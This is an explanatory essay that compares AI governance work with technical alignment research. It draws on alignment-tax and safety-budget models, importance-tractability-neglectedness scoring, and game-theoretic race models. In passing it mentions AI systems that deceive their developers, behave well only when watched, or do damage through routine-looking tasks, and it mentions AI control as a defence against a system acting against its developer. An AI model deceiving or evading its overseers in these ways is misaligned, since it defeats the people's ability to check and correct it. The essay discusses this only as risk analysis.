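# AI governance work and technical alignment research: comparing their value by how far incentives can be changed

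## What are governance work and technical alignment work, and what does it mean to rank them?

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. People in the field worry most about catastrophes. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives two examples, mass loss of life and permanent loss of human control. People mostly work to lower this risk in one of two ways. Some try to build AI systems that behave as their developers intend, while others try to change what companies and governments are willing to do. Money and skilled people are scarce, so funders and people choosing a career ask which kind of work deserves more of them. The answer depends a good deal on how far anyone can change the incentives of those who build AI.

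Technical alignment work is research on making AI systems behave as intended and on testing whether they do. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers work backwards from a trained neural network's weights to the procedures it has learned, which might show whether the system is deceiving its users. Other researchers build "model organisms", which are models they deliberately give a dangerous flaw in order to study it in the laboratory. More recently, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic data to a model's earliest training to give it better tendencies before the usual safety training begins.

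Governance work is research, advocacy and administration directed at the laws, agreements, company policies and norms that shape how people build and use AI. One product would be a licensing regime under which a regulator could block the release of a risky system. Another is a company's internal rules on what tests a model must pass before release. The best-known case is the American restriction on exports of advanced AI chips, which the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes in *Technical governance*. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of chips above a performance threshold. Within months Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design but one specification changed to bring it below the threshold. Companies could also use the controlled chips remotely, through the cloud, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to close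 that gap.

Some work belongs to both fields. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. It defines the technical part of governance as engineering and analysis that help governance succeed without directly making any AI system safer. Examples include reliable evaluations of what a model can do and methods for verifying agreements, such as confirming where a chip is or what kind of computation a data centre has run. These are hard computer science problems, but the purpose of solving them is to let a regulator or a rival state check that others are keeping their commitments.

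*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) instead classes safety evaluations as alignment efforts, because a worrying result can stop a developer from releasing a misaligned system. Both classifications are reasonable, since engineers can use a test to decide what to fix and regulators can use the same test to decide what to block. A sensible way to sort a mixed project is by whether its success would change the cost of building a safe system or someone's willingness and ability to insist on one. Evaluations will often change both, so anyone comparing total spending on the two fields should say which field they counted evaluations under.

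### The alignment tax and the safety budget

A safe AI system may be harder to build than an unsafe one, or perform worse. Researchers call this disadvantage the alignment tax, or safety tax. The entry on the term at LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, counts extra developer time, extra computing power and lost performance. The entry also describes two extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. At the maximum, aligning a system removes everything useful about it, so the only choices are an unsafe system or none. The actual tax is probably somewhere in between.

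According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea of an alignment tax came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the term popular. *Current work in AI alignment*, a talk Christiano gave in April 2020, discussed ways to reduce the tax. The field has since settled on two kinds of response, a division it credits to him. One is to reduce the tax, either by speeding up work on kinds of algorithm that researchers already know how to align or by making the existing kinds easier to align. The other is to get actors to accept the tax. EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, a reference entry from the effective altruism community, mentions persuading individual actors to do so and helping groups coordinate so that they can all accept it together.

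As a first approximation, this puts technical work on one side and governance on the other, but that reading leaves out part of what governance is for. Shah (2019), in *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*, summarised an earlier version of Christiano's scheme and noticed that policy appears in it twice, once as a way to pay technical taxes and once as a way to handle the effects of AI on the world. The second group includes the case of a perfectly aligned system whose owner wants to do something terrible with it, which Guest and colleagues call the "bad principal problem". Cheaper alignment makes this problem worse, and their remedies are governance measures, such as denying malicious actors access to large computing clusters.

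Researchers can measure a narrow version of the tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) deals with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and defines the tax as a fall in reasoning performance. If $J_0$ is performance before safety training and $J_1$ is performance afterwards, the tax is $J_0 - J_1$ when that number is positive. It is zero if performance stays the same or improves, and both are possible. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews the older measurements. When OpenAI trained its InstructGPT model on human feedback, the model got worse at some standard language tasks, though mixing some of the original training back in removed much of the loss. In other experiments, similar training reduced performance in models below about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and improved it in models with 13 and 52 billion. A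 survey of the field, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), accordingly recommends measuring safety and usefulness together and not assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

These results are encouraging about the tax on making today's models refuse harmful requests or follow instructions, but they are weak evidence about the tax that matters most for preventing catastrophe. That tax might consist mainly of months of delay while developers check that a much more capable system is not deceiving them. The tax also depends on how much safety a developer aims for, so a developer with a low target will report a low tax. Canale therefore proposes measuring it at a fixed safety level, as the capability lost in bringing a model up to a stated target.

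The second quantity is the safety budget, which is how much performance, speed or money an actor is willing to give up for safety, or that others can make it give up. Buck Shlegeris compares the two quantities in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a June 2026 essay from Redwood Research, which researches ways to control untrustworthy AI. Better safety techniques provide more safety for each unit of usefulness lost, while a larger budget means the developer gives up more usefulness. What the developer does for safety can range from adopting ordinary safety measures to not training or releasing a model at all.

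Suppose a safe version of some system would slow a company's progress by 20 percent, but the company will accept only a 5 percent slowdown, so it builds the unsafe version. Researchers could fix this by finding a safety method that slows progress by only 5 percent. A regulator could fix it by making the company accept 20 percent. They could also each do part of the work, with researchers reducing the slowdown to 12 percent and the regulator making the company accept that much. *Alignment Pretraining* similarly argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to implement and does little damage to general capabilities.

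A budget can also be an amount of time. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts scenarios by political will and the lead time for safety work that goes with it. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years, and a US government effort might secure one to three. A leading company acting alone would have only its own head start of about two to nine months.

Technical and political work overlap. Shlegeris argues that if a developer doubts that the risk is real, a core way to raise its budget is to produce evidence that convinces it, and much of that evidence has to come from technical researchers. The idea of a budget also assumes that the developer puts whatever it gives up into the measures that improve safety most. But a company that acts to satisfy regulators, the public or its own poorly informed staff will choose measures that satisfy them, some of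 which may be safety theatre. Shlegeris thinks these cases are plausibly the more important ones. If so, a campaign that doubles companies' safety budgets could do much less than double the safety.

### Racing incentives and malleability

Safety budgets are small partly because developers have rivals. Racing incentives are the rewards and fears that lead an actor to move faster, or take more risk, than it would without rivals. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes an economic model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms compete to be first to build AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and as more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed.

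*AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that competitive pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. This is most plausible where alignment makes a product more useful, since customers will pay for that. It is less plausible for safety measures that customers never notice.

People's behaviour also doesn't establish what their incentives are. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) points out that many people can build AI very fast even when speed isn't their best selfish move. They may be mistaken about what they stand to win. This matters for policy because people who take the race for granted often assume that every rival is committed to it and won't change course, so they give up on coordination before trying it.

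Whether a rival really is immovable depends on how malleable its incentives are. Malleability here means how much an actor's incentives, and so its safety budget, change for each unit of outside effort. The term is informal, with no agreed unit or test. It is separate from strength, since a strong incentive can be quite malleable and a weak one can be fixed.

Suppose a company expects to earn $10 billion by releasing a product six months early and untested. It has a strong incentive to do so, but a short law could remove that incentive. If a new liability rule meant the company could expect to pay $12 billion in damages, it would expect to lose money by releasing early. Now suppose two governments each see only a modest advantage in beating the other to some military use of AI. No court can fine either of them, neither can see inside the other's laboratories, and neither listens to foreign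 charities or academics. Outsiders may have no way to change these governments' incentives, even though the rivalry is weak.

Game theory gives some support to the claim that strong incentives can be changed. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models an idealised race in which suitable penalties for unsafe teams and rewards for safe ones can lead teams to act safely even when they would otherwise prefer to sacrifice safety for speed. In the same model, when the danger is low, very effective punishment suppresses innovation that would have benefited everyone, so a large change in incentives can make things worse.

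How far incentives can be changed also depends on who is trying to change them. A legislature can change a company's incentives with one statute. A charity with a million dollars can only make a statute somewhat more likely to pass or somewhat better written. So even if companies respond sharply to law, spending money on advocacy may not be a cheap way to change their behavior.

### Three questions that people run together

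"Governance matters more than alignment research" could mean that governance addresses the larger problem, that an extra dollar would do more good there, or that a particular person should work on it. One of these can be true without the others.

The two problems may not be comparable in size. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if the tax on a safe system exceeds the leading developer's budget. A technique that cut the tax to zero would prevent it, and so would a law that raised the budget far enough. Each problem is then responsible for all of the risk, so their shares don't add up to 100 percent. In other cases, one problem matters more than the other. If a developer means to misuse a well-aligned system, reducing the tax won't help. If nobody knows how to align a system on any budget, raising the budget helps only if it makes the developer willing not to build the system.

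A ranking for funders compares marginal value, the good done by the next unit of money or labour. This depends on the size of the problem, how much progress extra effort produces, and how much others are already doing. Guest and colleagues give an example from alignment research. Work that mainly makes AI systems more useful may be valuable, but companies have strong reasons to pay for it themselves, so a government or foundation that funds it adds little and may only replace what a company would have spent. The next project in a field can therefore be nearly worthless even if the average one is excellent. Such rankings can also go out of date, because a neglected field stops being neglected if enough money follows the advice.

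What a given person should do depends on their skills and circumstances. 80,000 Hours reports that policy organisations are badly short of people with quantitative training, and that even a bachelor's degree in computer science often makes someone highly valued in Washington. It also notes, in *AI policy in the US government*, that most federal jobs require US citizenship and that political and relationship-building skills count for as much as subject knowledge. The useful concept here is comparative advantage, which a person has in a task if doing it means giving up less other valuable work than anyone else would. It need not be the task they do best. An interpretability researcher in London who lacks US citizenship and dislikes committee work could agree that the next dollar should go to policy work in Washington and still be right to stay in technical research.

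## How can the two kinds of work be compared on one scale?

To rank governance work against technical alignment work, a funder has to express both in the same unit, such as how much a million dollars lowers the probability of catastrophe. Nobody can measure that directly, so people use simplified models. Charitable funders have a general formula for comparing problems, from malaria to nuclear war, and Redwood Research has a model specific to AI developers.

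### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The general formula splits the value of an extra dollar into three parts. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed an informal version around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a charitable research project, and Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote the quantitative version in late 2014. It is a product of three ratios, which stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness:

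$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}}\times\frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}}\times\frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}=\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

The percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so both cancel, leaving the good done per dollar.

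Suppose, with invented figures, that solving a problem entirely would cut the probability of catastrophe by 4 percentage points, or 400 basis points. Suppose also that the field receives $200 million a year, and that doubling this would solve a tenth of the problem. Solving 1 percent of the problem then cuts the probability by 4 basis points, each 1 percent increase in funding solves 0.1 percent of the problem, and an extra $1 million is a 0.5 percent increase. Multiplying these three figures gives a reduction in the probability of catastrophe of 0.2 basis points per extra $1 million.

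The formula works best when each doubling of a field's resources solves about the same share of its problem. Cotton-Barratt argued that this is often reasonable to expect when nobody knows how hard a problem is. If the solution could cost anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion, then raising funding from $10 million to $20 million is about as likely to solve the problem as raising it from $100 million to $200 million. The benefit from resources $R$ is then roughly $k \log R$ plus a constant, so the next dollar adds $k/R$, and a field with ten times the funding gets a tenth as much from it.

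Plenty of governance work doesn't follow this pattern. A campaign for a bill may achieve almost nothing until it wins over a majority of legislators, and then nearly everything at once. Up to that point, each dollar spent makes the next one more valuable. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed a version of the framework that can handle constant or rising returns. According to the EA Forum, it replaces neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how existing work affects the cost-effectiveness of additional work. *Against neglectedness* argues more broadly that the usual definitions give neglectedness too much weight.

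The result also depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries of a problem. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. In the same way, someone could make governance look better by comparing its most promising project with the whole of alignment research, or make alignment look better by doing the reverse. Work that companies do for their own reasons also complicates the comparison. 80,000 Hours usually counts only deliberate effort when it measures neglectedness, then lowers its estimate of tractability to account for other work that helps solve the problem. An analyst who forgets the second step will overrate research that AI companies already do to improve their products.

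Even careful scores are rough. 80,000 Hours uses a logarithmic scale on which two points mean a tenfold difference, and it treats a gap of three points or less as a close call. By that standard, the comparison would still be a close call if governance work appeared to do ten times as much good per dollar as alignment research.

The biggest difficulty for this comparison, though, is that the formula scores each problem separately. Governance and alignment are two ways of preventing the same catastrophe, and progress on one changes the value of progress on the other, so a proper comparison needs a model that includes both. For example, if researchers found a way to align AI at no extra cost, a law that forced companies to pay for alignment would be worth much less.

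### The safety-usefulness tradeoff

Shlegeris's essay for Redwood Research models how safety techniques and safety budgets compare. A developer can choose among many combinations of safety measures, each of which sacrifices some usefulness. For any given loss of usefulness, some combination gives the most safety. Plotting these best combinations produces a curve that economists call a Pareto frontier. A developer on the frontier can get more safety only by giving up more usefulness. Better safety techniques push the frontier outwards, while a larger safety budget moves the developer along it towards more safety.

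*SAVeR²* tries to push the frontier out by improving safety without losing general ability. It first trains a reasoning model to consider safety as it thinks, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally trains the model on verifiable rewards. Developers might also push the frontier out by concentrating their safety spending on the most dangerous actions. In *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, Ozzie Gooen points out that making 0.1 percent of an AI system's actions 100 times more expensive adds only about 10 percent to the total cost. The saving depends on knowing which actions are dangerous, and a deceptive system might do its damage through tasks that looked routine.

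Governments have several ways to move a developer along the frontier. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider and the firms that pay for access to its system. In that model, audits and fines increase investment in safety but reduce profits, which might slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies increase both investment and profits, but the government has to fund them.

Shlegeris gives two different reasons why a developer's safety budget might be limited. A "rushed reasonable developer" shares the beliefs and values of the people who want safety, but has to hurry. For example, it may have a rival a year behind and think that letting it catch up would be disastrous. Safety could then mean the chance that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe, and usefulness could mean the chance that nobody else causes one.

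Better techniques help such a developer. Capability research can help too, since a more powerful developer has more room to be cautious, but Shlegeris expects this effect to be weaker than it sounds because advances leak to rivals through products, new hires and hacking. Pressing the developer to sacrifice more usefulness would be a mistake because, if it is reasonable, it has already struck the balance that minimises total risk. Governance work would do more good by slowing the rival, which would let the developer slow down as well.

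With "limited political will", the developer puts less weight on the risk than the people trying to influence it, who may think misalignment more likely or care less about profits. Usefulness now means whatever the developer wants, safety means what the people pressing it want, and those people clearly gain from a larger budget. The model fits best when employees bargain directly with the company, for example by threatening to quit. The company agrees to changes up to some total cost, and the employees choose the ones that reduce risk most for that cost. Because they work there, they can also check that the company makes the changes.

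Such a budget could be tiny. In an earlier essay, *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris imagines ten worried employees at a careless company, with perhaps 3 percent of its computing power and very little influence. One commenter thought 0.3 percent was more likely. Anything the ten introduce must require few resources and be easy to comply with, or the company will reverse it. Shlegeris concluded that researchers should develop low-budget techniques now. By 2026 he still expected such techniques to matter but had become relatively more interested in getting companies to make bigger sacrifices.

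### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Measure the alignment tax and the safety budget in points, where each point is one percent of a developer's speed, and call a system safe if the budget covers the tax. Nobody knows either number in advance, so let the shortfall (the tax minus the budget) follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 20. The chance of safety is the chance that the shortfall is zero or less:

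$$P(\text{safe})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{0-10}{20}\right)=\Phi(-0.5)\approx 31\%$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point $z$ standard deviations from its mean.

If researchers cut the tax by 5 points, or campaigners raise the budget by 5 points, the mean shortfall drops to 5 and the chance of safety rises to about 40 percent. Suppose $100 million buys either 2 points off the tax or 4 points of budget.

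| Use of $100 million | Mean shortfall | Chance of safety | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 points | 30.9% | – |
| Research: tax falls by 2 points | 8 points | 34.5% | 3.6 percentage points |
| Governance: budget rises by 4 points | 6 points | 38.2% | 7.4 percentage points |

Governance work does about twice as well because each point costs half as much. Close to the starting position, each point adds about 1.8 percentage points to the chance of safety, whether it comes from governance or research, so the ranking in this model depends on what a point costs for each. If companies' incentives were less malleable and $100 million bought only 1 point of budget, governance would gain 1.8 percentage points and research would do better. A mean shortfall larger than 10 would lower the expected gain from both kinds of work, but that alone is no reason to change their order.

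Real projects rarely deliver a predictable number of points. A $100 million campaign might have a 10 percent chance of passing a law worth 40 points and otherwise achieve nothing. 80,000 Hours would score this the same as a guaranteed gain of 4 points, which it considers a good approximation. In the example, the expected gain is 6.2 percentage points, not the 7.4 that this approximation gives, because the law would often raise the budget further than safety required.

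The example also assumes that reducing the tax does not change the budget. But a developer might take more risk because safety has become easier, which economists call risk compensation.

A single shortfall figure hides how the safety tax changes as AI improves. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) draws the tax as a curve that depends on how capable the technology is. The height of the curve's peak probably matters most for coordination. Coordination should be fairly easy if safety never needs more than 0.1 percent of what developers invest in capabilities, but it will have to be very serious if safety needs 1,000 times as much. A sudden peak may also be harder to meet than a gradual one, and a long peak harder than a brief one. A governance effort could therefore do most of its good by raising safety budgets for one dangerous year, even if it barely changed the average budget.

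Safety also comes in degrees, as Cotton-Barratt notes. A developer that bears most of the tax may remove most of the risk, whereas in the worked example it removes none.

### How far a technique or a law reaches

The worked example has only one developer. Suppose there are three, each with the same odds and independent of the others, and an unsafe system from any of them causes a catastrophe. The chance that all three are safe is about 2.9 percent. A technique that takes 2 points off everyone's tax raises that chance by 1.2 percentage points. A law that adds 4 points to one developer's budget raises it by 0.7, so research is now worth more. If the law covers two of the three, it raises the chance by 1.6, and governance is worth more again. If the three developers always had the same shortfall before the law, a law that missed even one of them would add nothing.

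Some techniques should spread easily, such as the method in *Alignment Pretraining*, which needs no new algorithms or architecture. But companies keep some of their safety research to themselves. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites Calvin French-Owen's 2025 reflections on OpenAI, where he says most of the company's safety work is unpublished, and a press report that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Much of this research probably goes unpublished for innocent reasons, such as lack of time to write papers. A company might also hold research back to be the only safe supplier, or to avoid criticism for not using an expensive method it had discovered.

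Publishing a technique doesn't make anyone use it. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that without regulation, cautious companies will adopt new safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones will ignore them and pull ahead. This is a real concern for safeguards that add much expense or delay. It is little concern for techniques that add almost none or that improve the product, since reckless companies would want those too.

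A law can compel reckless companies as well as cautious ones, but only within its jurisdiction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a government may hesitate to slow its own developers if it expects other countries not to adopt comparable measures. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar difficulty among companies. In the model, when one company slows to the pace that would be best for all of them together, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring.

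Strict regulation may not make even local companies careful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* describes the European Union as a leader in AI safety regulation, yet it ranks Mistral, the top European AI company, last on safety. Mistral is only one company, and it might have scored even lower without the rules. But its ranking is a reason not to count a law as 4 points of budget just because it has passed.

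### When one side is missing

In the worked example, raising the budget by one point has the same effect as lowering the tax by one point. In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an early essay on Arbital, Christiano similarly thought that strength in either the technical or the social approach could make up for weakness in the other, but that any solution needed progress on both. He thought society had a good chance of handling a 10 percent efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems, but probably couldn't handle a tenfold one. With a tenfold gap, the share of the world's influence held by those using unsafe systems could grow by a factor of 30 to 1,000 in a decade, so even a few such users would soon matter.

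Christiano concluded that researchers should aim to make safe systems almost as efficient as unsafe ones, but need not close the gap entirely. He argued that going from 10 percent to 90 percent of unsafe systems' efficiency was worth more than going from 1 percent to 10 percent, because society could probably manage the remaining gap.

When either side is close to zero, multiplication describes the situation better than subtraction. Let $q$ be the safety a developer gets for each point it spends and $b$ the number it spends, so total safety is $q \times b$. An excellent technique achieves nothing if no company will spend points on it, and neither does a large budget with no working techniques to spend it on, unless the developer uses that budget to stop building. A 10 percent improvement in either number raises the total by 10 percent, so the next dollar should go wherever it buys the larger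 percentage improvement. That will often be the side that has had less attention.

Gan's model includes the same kind of dependence between safety research and extra time. The danger of catastrophe in a given month is

$$\lambda=(h+k\dot F)\,e^{-S}$$

where $h$ is the danger from using AI at its current level of capability, $k\dot F$ is the danger from training more capable systems (which grows with the pace of progress, $\dot F$), and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. On Gan's assumptions, a year of safety research multiplies the danger at every later level of capability by about 0.36, so slowing down is well worth it. But if safety research taught nobody anything, $S$ would never grow. A slower developer would face the same danger from each advance in capability and would also spend more months exposed at every level. Delay would make a catastrophe more likely.

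Safety research does poorly in Gan's model if companies keep racing. If every company must devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, up from 5 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 53.6 percent. If the companies instead keep to a common slower pace, it falls to 4.1 percent. These figures come from an illustrative scenario that assumes sharply diminishing returns to computing power used for safety, so that five times as much makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. More productive safety research would narrow the difference between the two results.

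A developer also has to know how much danger it faces. *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, by Joe Carlsmith, lists risk evaluation as a separate requirement, alongside progress on safety and the ability to hold back capabilities. A company could be willing to pay the whole tax and still build an unsafe system because it didn't recognise the danger. Better evaluations would help that company even if its budget and the available techniques stayed the same.

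### Budgets that buy the wrong things

The worked example counts every point of budget as a point of safety, which leaves out the risk of safety theatre, Shlegeris's own objection to the Redwood Research model. Independent risk assessors, for instance, have to make arguments that a particular audience will accept, so the company will concentrate on the parts of the problem that the assessors can explain to that audience. Legislators have to choose countermeasures in advance and favour those an outsider can verify, and company lobbyists may then get the text changed.

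A law could avoid much of this by capping the risk itself, say at a fixed chance of AI takeover per year, and letting companies find the cheapest way to stay under the cap. Shlegeris thinks such a law is unlikely, and expects companies to impose a takeover risk of roughly 10 or 20 percent a year. A government that believed such a figure would do something far more drastic than negotiate over the cap. So if a company did meet the cap, Shlegeris would suspect that its risk assessment was wrong.

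In the worked example, if only half of the extra budget goes to measures that reduce the risk, the 4 points from governance work fall to 2, the same as for research. If less than half does, research is worth more, even though the budget is easier to raise. The comparison therefore requires estimates of both how far advocacy can raise safety budgets and how much of the extra money goes to measures that work.

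Advocates can make companies want to reduce risk and then steer that motivation towards useful measures. They can also ask for particular actions rather than think in terms of a general budget, and choose those actions partly by how much influence each would require. The influence required depends partly on the cost to the company, but it may depend more on how easy the request is to understand, which groups like it and whether anyone can check that the company complied.

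The objection is also a reason to value some technical research less, because companies may pass over the most efficient technique for one that outsiders can more easily demand. This is one reason Shlegeris gives for working on AI control (safeguards that should work even if an AI system acts against its developer). Outsiders can test those safeguards more reliably than they can test whether a system is aligned, so a company that isn't sincerely trying would find it harder to cheat.

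## Why do AI developers and states race, and which of the causes can be changed?

A developer is easier to persuade to spend more on safety if it is racing by mistake than if racing is in its interest. Estimating what governance work can achieve therefore requires some account of why companies and governments race. Researchers have built several small models of the race, and they disagree about whether it is a trap that nobody can escape alone or a mistake that better information could correct.

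### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

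A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival's AI succeeds, where $e$ is enmity. At $e=0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When $\mu$ is small, the teams differ little in skill and the one that takes the most risks wins.

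Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All $n$ teams then choose the same safety level and have the same chance of winning, $1/n$. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and each win it takes from a rival is worth $se$ to it. But the wins it would have had anyway become riskier, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

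$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With two teams, $\mu=1$ and $e=1$, each chooses a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

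| Teams | Enmity $e$ | Maximum capability $\mu$ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With $\mu=5$ and $e=0.5$, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

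Armstrong and colleagues (2013) were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. In their model, when all competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, so a leader who is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), however, describes a 2022 model in which revealing capabilities reduced risk in most races. The exceptions were highly rivalrous races in which cutting corners almost guaranteed victory. Basing a policy of secrecy on the 2013 result would therefore be unwise.

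Armstrong and colleagues thought outsiders could do little to change $\mu$, beyond steering research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage. They saw more room to lower enmity, by building trust or agreeing on common aims, and to reduce the number of teams through mergers.

But lowering the alignment tax has the same effect as raising $\mu$. If every team had to give up half as much of its score for complete safety, the race would run exactly as though $\mu$ had doubled. For two teams that know everyone's capability, starting from $\mu=1$ and $e=1$, halving either the tax or enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 percent. If the teams know only their own capability, halving the tax lowers the chance to 33 percent, while halving enmity lowers it only to 56 percent. As in the earlier worked example, the ranking of governance and technical work depends on the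 resources each halving requires.

### Five things that make restraint easier

The 2013 model has a single round and no regulators or customers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use a simpler game that leaves room for them. Two developers each choose whether to cooperate, by developing AI responsibly, or to defect, by cutting corners. Let $p$ be the probability that one developer assigns to the other's cooperating. Its own payoff is $a$ if both cooperate, $b$ if it cooperates alone, $c$ if it defects alone and $d$ if both defect. Cooperating is its better choice when

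$$pa+(1-p)b>pc+(1-p)d$$

Each of the five quantities gives one factor that makes cooperation more likely.

| Factor | Change | Something that would help |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | $p$ rises | Evidence that the rival is keeping its commitments |
| Shared upside | $a$ rises | Customers who pay more for safe systems |
| Low exposure | $b$ rises | Smaller losses for a developer that is careful alone |
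| Low advantage | $c$ falls | Fines or damages for getting ahead by cutting corners |
| Shared downside | $d$ falls | Penalties that reach every careless developer |

Trust and payoffs reinforce each other. If a law reduces what a rival could gain by cutting corners, a developer has more reason to expect the rival to be careful, and so more reason to be careful itself. Distrust can spread in the same way, because a developer that expects its rival to cut corners has more reason to cut them too.

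Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make them bear more of the cost of their failures. All three are weaker for AI. Customers can't judge how safe a complex neural network is, and many victims of a failure wouldn't be customers. A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to avoid a global catastrophe than to avoid any other accident that would bankrupt it.

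Askell and colleagues call their analysis pessimistic because it assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Latecomers can sometimes do better by copying the leader and learning from its mistakes. The race may also have no end point, in which case developers deal with each other repeatedly and have reputations to protect.

### Where the pressure comes from

The most obvious pressure is commercial. Powerful AI would earn money at once, while research into how it behaves over long periods might earn nothing. This raises $c$, the reward for cutting corners alone, and lowers $b$, because a careful company can lose customers and investors. Mandatory safety tests or stricter liability would reduce $c$, and rivals wouldn't need to trust each other if the same rule bound them all. But Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who can't measure the risk may set rules that are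 far too strict or too loose. AI companies can also relocate fairly easily, so countries may compete for them by regulating less.

Governments also race because they fear that a rival with better AI would gain a military advantage they could never counter. In the 2013 model, this is high enmity. It also lowers $b$, since a state that holds back alone may be risking its security. A verified agreement would raise $p$ through inspections and lower $c$ through sanctions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) favour such agreements in *Against racing to AGI* but acknowledge that inspections can expose secrets. Better algorithms may also eventually make it possible to build dangerous systems without the large data centres that inspectors can find.

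They also consider deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced projects. This might slow everyone down for a while. But if projects became too well defended to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and one side might attack a data centre because it had misjudged what was inside.

A third pressure, regulatory capture, weakens the remedies for the other two. Companies and investors who profit from risky AI have the money and the motive to lobby for weaker rules. Suppose a developer that cuts corners pays a fine $F$ with probability $q$. Its reward is then $c-qF$, and lobbying can shrink both $q$ and $F$. Investors may pay for expected profits years in advance, so developers can afford lobbyists before releasing a dangerous system. Early legislation, limits on lobbying and regulators with their own technical staff would help. But legislators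 would have to approve these measures while the companies were lobbying them, and much of the necessary expertise is inside the companies.

People may also race because they can't tell how dangerous the technology is. A system could produce excellent profits and other easily measured results for years before its faults appeared, and a deceptive system might behave well whenever anyone was watching. Developers would then overestimate $d$, the payoff from everyone racing. The 2013 model has no parameter for this, since its teams know exactly how likely they are to cause a disaster. Better safety tests and public demonstrations of failures would make the estimate more accurate, but only for dangers that someone knows how to test for. A reassuring result from a poor test could speed up the race.

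### When subsidies make a race safer

Governments can also change the commercial pressure by changing the price of computing power. Jensen and colleagues model developers who buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. For each developer,

$$s=\frac{A\,X_s^{\alpha}}{P^{\theta}},\qquad P=B\,X_p^{\beta}$$

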